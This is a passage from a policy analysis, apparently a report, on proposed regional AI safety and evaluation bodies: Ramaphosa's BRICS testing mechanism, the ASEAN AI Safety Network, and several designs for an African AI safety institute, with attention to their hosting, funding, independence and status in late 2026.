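Leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on Saturday 12 September, the day before Ramaphosa spoke. His speech came too late to influence the text, though South African officials could have raised the idea during drafting.

The Xinhua summary *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which leaders recognise that it presents "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". The summary does not mention an evaluation body, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a short news item could easily omit a clause from a long declaration. South African coverage is stronger evidence. SAnews reported Ramaphosa's proposal and the adoption of the declaration in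 the same article, without suggesting that leaders had backed the proposal. A government news agency would normally report such a success for its president, so the declaration probably does not take up the proposal.

Leaders did acknowledge a different proposal, from South Africa and Brazil, for an international panel on inequality. In the Chinese text of the declaration, 中国网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), they "take note" of it. This is about the least leaders can do for a proposal, because it records that the proposal exists without agreeing to it, but it gives officials a phrase to build on the following year. There is no report of South Africa having a partner for the AI mechanism.

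The passage on digital technology is more relevant. According to SAnews, leaders called for action on malicious software, disinformation and deepfakes, and for "globally interoperable common rules and standards for supply chain security". They also welcomed a new UN mechanism on how states behave in cyberspace. A government that wanted joint AI testing could present it as a way to check imported digital products, which would need less new agreement than a body to address the dangers of advanced AI. But the passage ties cooperation to "each country's national priorities", so no member has promised to accept another's test results.

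### Reactions and later steps

The clearest endorsement at the summit came from Ramaphosa, who said that South Africa agreed with President Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS "AI ecosystem". The headline of Patel (2026), *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*, puts this support ahead of the warnings. The South African, Chinese and Turkish news reports on the speech record no other leader supporting Ramaphosa's evaluation mechanism. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) included the proposal and all four of its elements in Ramaphosa's words, so Chinese state media were at least willing to report it. However, the headline described the evaluation body as an inclusive framework, which is easier to agree with.

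Other BRICS meetings in 2026 focused on existing commitments and on access to AI. At their May meeting, foreign ministers welcomed the AI summit that India had hosted in February and committed members to carrying out the leaders' 2025 statement, according to NDTV (2026). In late October, six weeks after Ramaphosa's speech, representatives of members' parliaments meeting in New Delhi supported equitable access to AI for the Global South. Prokerala's report of the meeting mentions no move towards a testing body.

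Scientists might be a better audience for the proposal. In a joint statement for their 2026 forum, the BRICS Science Academies (2026) noted that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". Their theme was sustainable development rather than model testing, but the academies already work together and could nominate experts. Some academies are close to their governments, so their nominees would not necessarily be independent, but the group would probably be more technical than one nominated by foreign ministries.

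### Earlier designs for joint work on AI

Ramaphosa had earlier BRICS work to build on. In August 2023 Xi told the BRICS summit in Johannesburg that members had agreed to launch an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a joint telecommunications research body with branches in member countries. Xi wanted the group to exchange information, guard against risks and develop frameworks and standards for governing AI. This is useful preparation for an evaluation body, because two laboratories can compare results only if they have agreed what to measure and how. But a study group of officials and telecoms researchers has no obvious need to test a frontier model, and it is not independent of the governments that send its members.

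China then created its own centre, the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, which Xi announced at the 2024 summit in Kazan. A photograph in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) shows the centre's logo in Shanghai in May 2025. As its name suggests, its purpose is to spread the use of AI. It has a host and a sponsor, which Ramaphosa's mechanism lacks, but a Chinese centre that evaluated Chinese models would struggle to persuade buyers in other countries.

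The BRICS Think Tanks Council offered another route in 2025, when it advised leaders on AI governance, among other themes, during Brazil's presidency. The council brings together research institutes from the member countries, several of which are close to the state. Brazil's representative, Ipea, is a federal research institute, and South Africa's is a public statutory body. Such institutes can draft a plan and know which officials must approve it. They are less suited to running the tests, which need machine-learning engineers more than policy analysts, and they would find it awkward to publish a result that embarrassed the ministry that funds them.

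The proposed AI Safety and Opportunities Collaborative would be a permanent scientific panel based in the Global South. It is closer to Ramaphosa's mechanism than the other proposals are, since both put scientists at the centre. They differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. A scientific panel usually assesses existing research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. This costs little and requires no permission from developers, but the panel can't fill gaps in the research. If nobody has tested a new model's safeguards in Hausa, for example, the panel can recommend the test but has no result to report.

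A permanent panel would be valuable in BRICS, where the chair and its priorities change every January, because it could follow the same question through several presidencies. It could also appoint individual scientists, including some from countries outside BRICS, without giving their governments a vote.

| Design | Task | Who takes part | Independence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
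| Ramaphosa's mechanism | Scientific evaluation of AI | BRICS; role of partners not stated | Promised, but with no rules to protect it | Proposed by South Africa |
| AI study group | Exchange information; develop frameworks and standards | BRICS members, through a joint research institute | Low, since governments set its direction | Agreed in 2023 |
| China-BRICS centre | Development and cooperation | China and other BRICS countries | Low, with China as sponsor and host | Established in Shanghai |
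| BRICS Think Tanks Council | Policy advice to leaders | Research institutes from members | Varies; several institutes are close to the state | Operating; advised on AI in 2025 |
| AI Safety and Opportunities Collaborative | Continuing scientific assessment | Scientists on a panel based in the Global South | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Proposed |

These designs could be combined, with the study group agreeing on methods, national laboratories running the tests, and a permanent panel judging what the results mean. This would also keep the Shanghai centre, which promotes AI, from deciding whether a model is safe. However, no known BRICS document combines them in this way, and each new body adds meetings for the same few specialists.

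### What China's presidency could change

China takes the BRICS chair in January 2027, and BRICS leaders have pledged their full support for its presidency and for a summit in China. The chair sets the agenda, calls the meetings and prepares the first drafts of declarations. It cannot get a text adopted over a member's objection, but it can set up a working group and a deadline for a proposal, or leave the proposal off the agenda.

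Chinese writing on BRICS and AI suggests which parts of Ramaphosa's plan would get that treatment. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared in time for China's main AI conference in July. The Chinese edition, *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作* (江, 2026), gives three motives for cooperation: economic development, a stronger voice in the world, and freedom from developed countries' technological restrictions and their monopoly on rule-making. Its treatment of security is therefore more about dependence on rich countries than about how the models behave. Li Xiuquan, who directs a research centre at a Chinese state institute for scientific information, made a similar case at a conference in Shanghai that a South African ministerial delegation attended. Mzekandaba reports that Li spoke of open-source technology, shared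 datasets and exchange programmes.

All of this suits sovereign AI capacity much better than independent evaluation. The easiest outcome in 2027 would be for China to fund training, computing and open models through its proposed ecosystem and give South Africa partial credit for the idea, while the testing body is postponed. South Africa has made that easier by endorsing Xi's plan without, as far as the reports show, asking for anything on evaluation in return.

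China might still have reasons to support testing. Its companies want foreign hospitals, banks and ministries to adopt their models, and a credible report from a body that includes Indian and Brazilian scientists would reassure buyers more than a Chinese certificate. China could also respond to American government evaluations of Chinese systems with evidence that does not come from Beijing. The reports would serve these purposes only if the body were free to publish bad results. Few people outside China would believe reports from a mechanism that China both hosted and controlled, and India, which has its own institute and a long border dispute with China, would be unlikely to use them.

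Brazil's position is less clear. As BRICS chair in 2025, it secured a leaders' statement that put national rules and the UN at the centre of AI governance, and it might see a BRICS testing body as competing with the UN's work. But it recently joined South Africa in proposing an expert panel on inequality, so it does not object in principle to asking scientists for advice.

BRICS took about three years to set up the New Development Bank, even though its members were serious about it. Leaders meeting in New Delhi in 2012 asked their finance ministers to study the idea. They signed the treaty in 2014, and the bank opened in Shanghai the following year. BRICS had five members then, and all of them liked the bank's purpose and could hope to borrow from it. An AI evaluation body would have to satisfy at least ten members, and criticism of products that some of them make is less attractive than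 loans.

A request for a feasibility study would therefore be a realistic goal for the 2027 summit. Members that wanted to move faster could start without a summit decision. Laboratories in India, Brazil and South Africa could each test the same open-weight Chinese model in local languages, using the same method, and publish the results together. They would need neither a treaty nor the developer's permission. China's reaction to an unflattering result would show how much independence a larger body could expect.

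## The Southeast Asian AI safety network

ASEAN has gone further than BRICS, because its leaders have formally agreed to create a joint body. On 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur, they adopted a declaration on establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI Safe. The declaration was a decision to set up the network, although some headlines at the time reported a launch. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that the network has opened an office, hired staff or received a budget.

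### How Malaysia brought it about

Malaysia proposed the network and did most of the preparation. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025, as Malaysia began its year in the ASEAN chair. According to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), the Malaysian digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. The ministry worked through a technology policy centre that MyDIGITAL, a government agency, runs with the World Economic Forum. In August, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said in his *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025) that Malaysia was leading members in developing a declaration. ASEAN's leaders adopted it two months later.

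The network went from endorsement to a leaders' declaration in nine months, which is quick for ASEAN. Malaysia had made it one of the "Priority Economic Deliverables" for its year as chair, so it had a strong reason to get a text adopted by the October summit. Malaysia had less control over what came next, because the Philippines took the chair in 2026 with its own priorities.

In the *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025), ASEAN's ministers expanded the responsibilities of the existing Working Group on AI Governance to support work on AI policy, safety, laws and standards. So when Malaysia started to design the network, ASEAN already had officials dealing with AI safety, and the design had to accommodate them.

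### What leaders agreed

The declaration, which ASEAN (2025) published after the summit, opens with members' shared interest in unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks". CADE, a project on civil society's role in digital policy, gives the fullest summary of its terms. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* states that the network will be voluntary and non-binding and will respect national sovereignty. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* also describes it as voluntary. A government could presumably stay out of a project or withhold a test result without breaking any rule.

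The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines and support national and regional safeguards. It responds to mostly everyday risks, such as misinformation, fraud and cross-border harm, and to large differences in members' technical capacity. In his speech to BRICS, Ramaphosa put much more emphasis on AI systems that act on their own or help with weapons.

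CADE does not list model testing among the functions of ASEAN AI Safe. Members could treat testing as research, but they would have to decide to do it and find a laboratory. As described so far, the network is closer to a coordinating office than to the British institute, which runs its own tests.

The declaration also names civil society, universities, companies and ASEAN's "dialogue partners" as outside partners. Dialogue partners are states and organisations with a formal relationship to ASEAN, such as Japan, China, the United States and the EU. CADE welcomes the inclusion of civil society, but the passage it quotes only calls for collaboration to include these groups, which does not by itself give them a seat or a vote.

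Leaders left it to their ministers to decide how the network will operate and to find a "sustainable" way to fund it. Malaysia, as lead proponent, was to coordinate this work and bring a formal proposal to the digital ministers for endorsement.

### The planned structure

Malaysia is to host a permanent secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, which would coordinate programmes and activities. A governing council of senior officials would reportedly oversee it. The digital ministers' public texts of January 2026 don't mention a council, so its membership and rules may still change. The network would join a chain of ASEAN bodies that already deal with AI:

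| Body | Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN summit | Heads of government; adopted the declaration | Usually meets twice a year |
| Digital Ministers' Meeting | Settles the network's operating framework and funding | Next meets in January 2027 |
| Digital Senior Officials' Meeting | Leads ASEAN's work on AI | Operating |
| Working Group on AI Governance | Supports the senior officials; contact point for foreign partners and companies | Operating |
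| ASEAN AI Safe governing council | Would oversee the network | Planned |
| ASEAN AI Safe secretariat | Would coordinate programmes from Kuala Lumpur | Planned |

The network has a modest place in this chain. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the digital ministers put joint work on AI safety "under the lead of" the working group and listed the network among ASEAN's "supporting mechanisms". The two bodies seem likely to overlap somewhat, because the working group is the contact point for governments and companies that want to discuss AI with ASEAN, and the network is supposed to work with many of the same partners.

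It is also unclear whether the network could publish anything on its own authority. If a university in Phnom Penh found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Khmer, a secretariat with authority to publish could warn all eleven health ministries within days. If the secretariat first needed the agreement of the working group and then of the senior officials, one reluctant member could hold up the warning while people kept using the chatbot.

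### From early 2026 to "within this year"

Two days after the declaration, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the network's headquarters would open in early 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025). That December, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that Malaysia would present its formal proposal in January and that the headquarters would follow.

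The digital ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. Their joint statement (ASEAN, 2026) noted members' commitment to "operationalise the Network" alongside the working group. The ministers did not announce a structure, a budget or an opening date, and the statement does not record that they approved an operating plan. The next day Gobind said that the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The endorsement was a smaller step than it sounded because the ministers' heads of government had already adopted the declaration.

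ASEAN's own statements added to the confusion. The January statement welcomed a World Bank work plan that included collaboration with the "newly established" network. But in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, delivered in Shanghai on 18 July, Secretary-General Kao (2026) said that the network "will be formally established within this year" and called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network. Kao's version is more reliable because it is later and a secretary-general has no reason to understate ASEAN's progress.

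### The Manila summit and after

The summit in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026 was an obvious occasion to launch the network, but the main digital result was the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ministers signed on 14 November and which should enter into force in early 2027. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) covers the agreement but not the network, which a short report from the opening day could easily have left out. However, according to Kao's July speech, the AI text that the Philippines was preparing for Manila concerned the growth of small businesses, not safety.

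Foreign governments made offers related to AI safety. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a new partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). It follows January's *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) on safe and trustworthy AI. Australia announced a package of digital cooperation and wanted to promote its own AI safety standards in the region. Malaysia called for ASEAN to work more closely with China on AI governance and safeguards, as The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reports. None of these announcements launched the network, but they suggest that it would have plenty of partners.

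Most recently, on 24 November, Gobind told parliament that Malaysia's government was still developing a national AI safety institute, which would research and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). So the regional network's host does not yet have a working institute of its own. Malaysia could need less money and fewer specialists if it housed the national institute and the regional network in the same building, but other members might then see the regional body as a Malaysian one.

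If nothing happens before the end of December, ASEAN will have missed Kao's target as well as Malaysia's original one. The next natural opportunity is the digital ministers' meeting in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, in January 2027. Singapore also takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027. In *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, Baharudin (2026) reports that Singapore's stated digital priorities are wider use of AI, shared tools for companies and easier movement of data between countries. Safety could fit within these priorities, but it is not one of the main ones.

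### Who might pay

A coordinating office would be cheap. An office with ten staff at $100,000 each, including overheads, and another $500,000 a year for meetings and training would cost $1.5 million a year, or about $136,000 for each of eleven members if they split it equally. ASEAN's charter already requires equal contributions to the main secretariat in Jakarta, so members are used to the principle. Equal shares would be a problem only if the network wanted a serious testing budget, because Laos and Timor-Leste would then have to pay as much as Singapore towards a much larger total.

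ASEAN also has a fund for digital projects, which has supported a dialogue with companies about AI. Project money suits a training course or a single study better than permanent salaries. Dialogue partners could fund the salaries, but they are competing with one another. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) presents Australia's offer alongside its effort to help the United States take control of AI supply chains from China. China has set up an AI industry innovation centre with ASEAN. If one of these rivals paid most of the network's costs, members close to a different rival might not trust the network's findings on that donor's products, so several small contributions would be safer than one large one.

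### What a network of national bodies can do

The best argument for a network is that ASEAN's members differ so much in AI expertise and regulation. Singapore has an AI safety institute, belongs to the international network of institutes and has organised tests of models in several languages. Vietnam has a binding AI law. Several other members have few AI specialists. A single regional laboratory would need all eleven governments to agree on a site, a director and a budget before it could test anything. In a network, Singapore's engineers could supply the software and methods while universities in Thailand or Cambodia found native speakers to write prompts and judge the answers. Governments that were not ready could join later.

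Supporters make a similar case. In *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*, Gonzalez quotes Adrian Marcellus, the head of MyDIGITAL, as hoping the network will combine members' strengths and give them a "better voice on the global stage". A joint request from a market of nearly 700 million people should carry more weight with a developer than a request from one small member such as Laos. Gobind called the network a platform for turning "shared principles into concrete action", meaning principles such as those in ASEAN's voluntary guides on AI ethics.

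ASEAN has some experience of technical cooperation like this. Its regional computer emergency response team lets national teams warn one another about cyberattacks, and the ministers reported in January 2026 that every member was using its information-sharing platform. Members are evidently willing to exchange sensitive technical information without a court or regulator to make them. They may be somewhat less willing to share test results through ASEAN AI Safe, because a country that reports a cyberattack can hope for useful warnings in return, while a ministry that shares a bad test result may be admitting that it bought a faulty product.

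Relying on one strong member also has drawbacks. If Singapore did most of the testing, it would probably choose most of the models and risks to test. The other members would lose much of their technical capacity if Singapore's government changed its mind or cut the budget.

### What it cannot compel

A voluntary network can't make a company hand over a model or make a member government disclose what it knows. Only national law can do that. Vietnam's AI law, for example, took effect on 1 March 2026 and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, including documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Suppliers and users of existing systems have until March 2027 to meet them, while hospitals, schools and financial firms get a further six months. Kashyap (2026) argues in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that judging a system's risk requires evidence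 from both its supplier and the institution using it, and that suppliers should disclose their tests.

If hospitals in Hanoi and Phnom Penh bought the same diagnostic system, Vietnam could require evidence of testing once the law applies in full. Cambodia would benefit only if Vietnamese officials were legally allowed to share that evidence and chose to do so. ASEAN AI Safe could ask the officials to share it and could provide a secure channel, but it could not require them to.

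Contracts offer a partial way round this. ASEAN already publishes model contract clauses for companies that send personal data across borders. The clauses are voluntary but become binding once they are in a signed contract. The network could draft similar clauses for buying AI, requiring suppliers to provide their test results and report major changes to the model. The Cambodian hospital could then obtain the evidence as a customer, without any new law. This would work only for buyers with enough bargaining power to insist on the clauses, and it would not cover chatbots that people download for themselves.

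Critics of the voluntary approach have tended to call for stronger rules in general rather than criticise this network. In June 2026 Indonesia urged ASEAN members to develop a framework for governing AI, warning that unequal access to the technology could deepen divides in the region, according to Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). Technology companies have pushed against stronger rules. Two days before Vietnam's law took effect, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium. ASEAN's dialogue with companies produced what the ministers described as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks".

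Respect for sovereignty is only part of the reason the network is so weak. ASEAN governments will accept common obligations when they expect enough trade in return, as shown by the digital economy agreement that ministers signed in Manila, which is legally binding across the region. AI testing offers them a less obvious reward, and some would worry that strict rules might drive investment to a neighbour. A binding duty to test or disclose would also need consensus, so companies could block it by persuading just one of the eleven governments to oppose it.

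## Proposals for an African AI safety institute

Researchers have published several designs for an African AI safety body, but African leaders, unlike those in Southeast Asia, have not agreed to create one. The most developed designs are in an essay by Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a brief for the American think tank Brookings, and the white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Timcke and two of the brief's three authors also worked on the white paper, so the proposals are better evidence of sustained interest in one small community than of experts independently reaching the same conclusion.

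### Timcke's case for self-determination

In *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (2024), Timcke notes that Africa imports almost all of its digital technology and argues that the standards and specifications inside these imports act as "a kind of shadow regulation". For example, a lender in Lusaka that buys a foreign credit-scoring system also gets its makers' idea of a trustworthy borrower, which no Zambian official has approved.

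Timcke's institute would study how models work, look for uses that meet African needs, assess the social effects of AI and help countries make their AI policies consistent with one another. It would also examine supply chains and watch for military and propaganda uses. He wants developers to disclose how they built a system and what they designed it to achieve, and to justify its decisions. Developers of large language models would struggle with this last demand, because the explanations a model generates don't always match the process that produced its answer.

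Timcke accepts that African institutions lack the resources to investigate frontier models thoroughly before release, but he sees this as a chance to make more use of local knowledge. His argument is reasonable for a credit-scoring system, which researchers can study in use, but less convincing for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because testers need to find that problem before release.

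The essay does not name a host, a source of funding or a first step. At a webinar in September 2025, Timcke added that the institute should be transnational and compared AI safety to peacekeeping, according to Research ICT Africa. He also warns that companies could use such an institute to make their own plans look legitimate.

### A continental institute within a wider plan

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an institute that would test locally developed models, research AI risks in the region and develop policies to reduce them. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Local teams would work on particular problems, such as misinformation, and the institute would help regulators and represent African priorities abroad.

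Local models are a sensible place to start testing because their developers have more reason to cooperate. A start-up in Kigali might welcome a test result it could show customers. But many African products probably run on foreign models, so testers would need to examine the whole product, including faults that come from the underlying model.

The institute is one part of a five-point plan. The others are a human-rights approach to AI policy, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

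The language tests look achievable. *AfriGuard* has about 1,000 prompts per language, so a test on the same scale in 25 languages would need about 25,000. If native speakers took two minutes to judge each answer, testing one model would take about 830 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. It would be harder to find reliable judges in every language and call them back whenever an important new model came out.

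The early-warning system is far more ambitious. It would monitor social media, messaging services and radio in real time for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, then alert journalists, peacebuilders and the authorities. Many messaging services encrypt conversations, so the system could scan those messages only if users forwarded them to it.

Governments could also misuse a warning service. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) report that networks of new accounts used AI-generated images to promote pro-government hashtags during Kenya's 2024 protests over a tax bill. They treat this as misuse of AI by the state. A service under government control might ignore such a campaign and report the protesters instead.

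The forum is the most detailed part of the plan. It would include all 55 African Union members, run for at least ten years under the Union's Commission, and publish a yearly report on AI safety in Africa. It would also draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on members' behalf. The Union's AI strategy already calls for an annual conference, so the forum would be easier to start than the institute. However, its report would have little substance without test results from the institute. The plan does not specify the order of its five parts or the institute's host, budget or legal form.

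### How few countries had begun work on AI safety

To show the need for this plan, the white paper cites a finding that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed "any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability". The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI and represents 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Worldwide, the index surveyed 19 areas of AI policy in 138 countries.

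A country needed only one of the index's three kinds of evidence to count as active, so work outside government could qualify it even if its government had done nothing.

The figure also leaves out 14 of the African Union's 55 members, so the share for the whole Union could be from 20 per cent, if none of them had any activity, to 45 per cent, if all of them did.

The index's researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so they missed South Africa's 2024 policy framework, which has a provisional section on safety and security. The finding is good evidence that few African countries had begun this work by late 2023, but it can't show how many have started since. Africa's average score for safety, accuracy and reliability was also the lowest of any region. The age of the data matters less for that comparison because every region's score comes from the same period.

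### A working group, then a task force

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) puts more weight on speed. It cites recommendations that give countries 12 to 24 months or more to build national AI governance, and argues that a regional body could act sooner.

The plan by Wiaterek and colleagues begins with the Africa AI Council, an advisory body that was still forming when they wrote. The Council would immediately convene a temporary working group of African AI safety experts to develop a common African position, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings, including those of the network of AI safety institutes. Wiaterek and colleagues describe Africa as excluded from that network. Kenya is in fact a member, but a single country gives the continent little representation.

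The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that models in use meet safety standards and to research how AI risks affect particular countries. It would also help governments build national units. As these units became able to run their own evaluations, the task force would become a forum for sharing methods. Few proposals for a new organisation plan for it to do less over time. The task force's staff might resist this change, so a fixed review date in its founding text would help.

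Wiaterek and colleagues leave open who would host the task force, how much autonomy it would have and how it would recruit. They suggest building on existing centres such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. They also don't explain how the task force could ensure that a model met its standards. The Council can only make recommendations, so a national regulator would have to act if a model fell short.

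### The Africa AI Council as a host

The Council belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments and various partners. Smart Africa announced the Council in Rabat in February 2025, according to TechAfrica News (2025), and its board formally established it that November. Wolfenden (2026) reports in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* that the members first met in person alongside a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. That was thirteen months after the announcement, which suggests the Council may not be the quick route Wiaterek and colleagues hoped for.

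The Council's job is to advise on AI development across six themes: infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Safety fits under governance, which covers regulation, standards and ethics, according to a 2025 call for nominations on iAfrica. The call also mentions working groups, so the Council could add one on safety without changing its structure. The report of the Barcelona meeting covers policy coordination, skills and AI adoption, but not testing.

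The Council's membership is a bigger problem for a safety body. The press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025) lists seven government ministers and eight independent members. The independents include Google's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa and Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa. Another directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which has Google funding, according to Tombe and Kilungu. None of the eight comes from an organisation devoted to AI safety.

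If the working group found that Google's Gemini gave dangerous medical advice in Yoruba, it would report this to the Council, which includes a Google executive. This is close to the danger that Timcke described. The Council could reduce that danger by letting the group publish its findings directly and by keeping company executives out of decisions about the group's work.

The Council's seven ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe, would give a working group useful access to governments. But South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia have no minister on the Council, and Smart Africa is separate from the African Union. The African Union Commission helped choose the Council's members, though, which gives the Council some claim to speak for the continent.

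### Lomé and an agency with powers

Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso, proposed a more powerful body at the Lomé Peace and Security Forum in Togo in October 2025. This single continental agency would set AI standards, coordinate technical help and respond quickly when AI threatened security. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* suggests that such an agency could also vet high-risk systems, certify purchases and train judges and election officials. It would need emergency powers to coordinate responses to cross-border incidents.

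These are mostly a regulator's functions, and governments would have to give the agency legal authority to carry them out. TechTrendsKE warns that a donor-funded coordinating body would lack enforcement powers, while an institute under the African Union might move too slowly. It prefers a small central hub with regional centres for computing and data. Even that would be difficult without reliable electricity, which roughly 600 million Africans lack.

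Zerbo's call brought the idea of an agency into diplomatic discussion, but the forum did not create one. There is no public sign that any group of governments has taken up the idea since.

### One institute or support for national units

The main proposals agree on the need for African expertise, but differ on who should hold it.

| Proposal | Main tasks | Host | Relation to governments | Order of steps | Left open |
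|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timcke | Study models and their social effects | Not named | Helps align national policies | Not given | Money, legal form |
| *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* | Test local models; research risks; seek to test frontier models | Not named | Advises governments and regulators | Not given | Budget, legal form |
| Wiaterek and colleagues | Agree a common position; check models; support national units | Africa AI Council for the working group | Advises the Council; links national units | Working group, task force, then a forum for national units | Task force's host and autonomy |
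| Zerbo's agency | Set standards; coordinate help; respond to threats | A new continental body | Would need powers from member states | Not given | Funding, extent of powers |

A working group could start soonest, since it needs little more than a host and some willing experts. An institute under the African Union could take from about a year to most of a decade, depending on its powers. In January 2016, African leaders adopted a statute for the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and they launched it a year later without waiting for national ratifications. The African Medicines Agency, which coordinates drug regulation, needed a treaty. Leaders adopted the treaty in 2019, it came into force in 2021, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025. A safety institute that only tested and advised could probably be set up by statute, but an agency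 that vetted and certified AI systems would be more likely to need a treaty.

National units would make a task-force model expensive. Putting five specialists in each of the African Union's 55 member states would take 275 people, so a task force could realistically help only a few countries at first. Smaller states would get more from a shared institute whose results they could use directly.

National units have one large advantage because their governments can make demands of suppliers. A health ministry can refuse to buy a diagnostic system until the company provides its test results, but a continental institute can only ask for them. Tombe and Kilungu recommend national oversight mechanisms partly because people experience AI's harms locally and enforcement requires strong state institutions. But in their Kenyan and Ethiopian cases, governments used AI for propaganda.

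A regional institute could investigate such campaigns more easily than a national unit, but only if it had its own budget and the right to publish. African Union status alone would not guarantee either, because member governments would influence the institute's funding and leadership. A university host would probably offer more independence but less authority, and ministers could more easily ignore the institute's findings.

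One compromise would be to follow the model of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which has a headquarters in Addis Ababa and regional centres that work with national public health institutes. An AI safety institute could similarly keep its testers in one or two places and ask each government to name an official to receive results and report problems. The institute could start at a university, and the African Union could recognise it later. Its testers could then begin with open-weight models before governments had settled the harder questions about powers and funding.

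### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a continental institute or of the safety working group that Wiaterek and colleagues proposed. On 1 December, B&FT's *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026) still called for African governments and businesses to develop the ability to evaluate AI independently.

Most of the newer bodies promote AI or give advice:

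| Body or project | Purpose | Role in testing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Council | Advice on AI development and governance | None announced | Operating |
| AI Leaders Collective | Turning Africa's AI priorities into results | None announced | Launched on 1 December 2026 |
| Africa Public Interest AI Council | Advice on public participation, languages, data and democracy | None announced | Recently announced |
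| Pan-African AI research centre | Research | Not settled | Framework in preparation in 2025 |
| Eswatini AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence | Training, standards and help with AI adoption | Laboratory proposed | Launched on 27 October 2026 |

Smart Africa created the AI Leaders Collective with the Digital Impact Alliance, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The Public Interest Council is separate from Smart Africa's Africa AI Council, despite the similar name. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* describes the Public Interest Council's role as advising governments. The research centre might eventually house a testing team, but the project is at an early stage. Qhala was working on a framework as part of its support for the Africa AI Council, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa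 AI Council*.

National plans are also at an early stage. Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani, has launched a "vision" for a National AI Trust, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*. In September, Kenya was working with Australia, the UK and other countries on an AI safety declaration focused on protecting children. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) does not mention plans for an institute.

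Smaller groups have made more progress on common rules. Six francophone West African countries adopted a shared AI governance framework in July 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). Niyel, an advocacy organisation, led the work. The six already share a working language, so they could also be a good starting group for joint testing, though the framework does not itself provide a laboratory.

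Eswatini's centre has the clearest plan to test AI systems. The country's national standards authority runs it with AICE Africa, which supplies AI governance and technical expertise. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) describes a laboratory that would assess systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. The centre will start with the authority's own operations, including a new AI platform for standards and certification work, and later expand into training and regional cooperation. The centre will not be able to offer certification until it has validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

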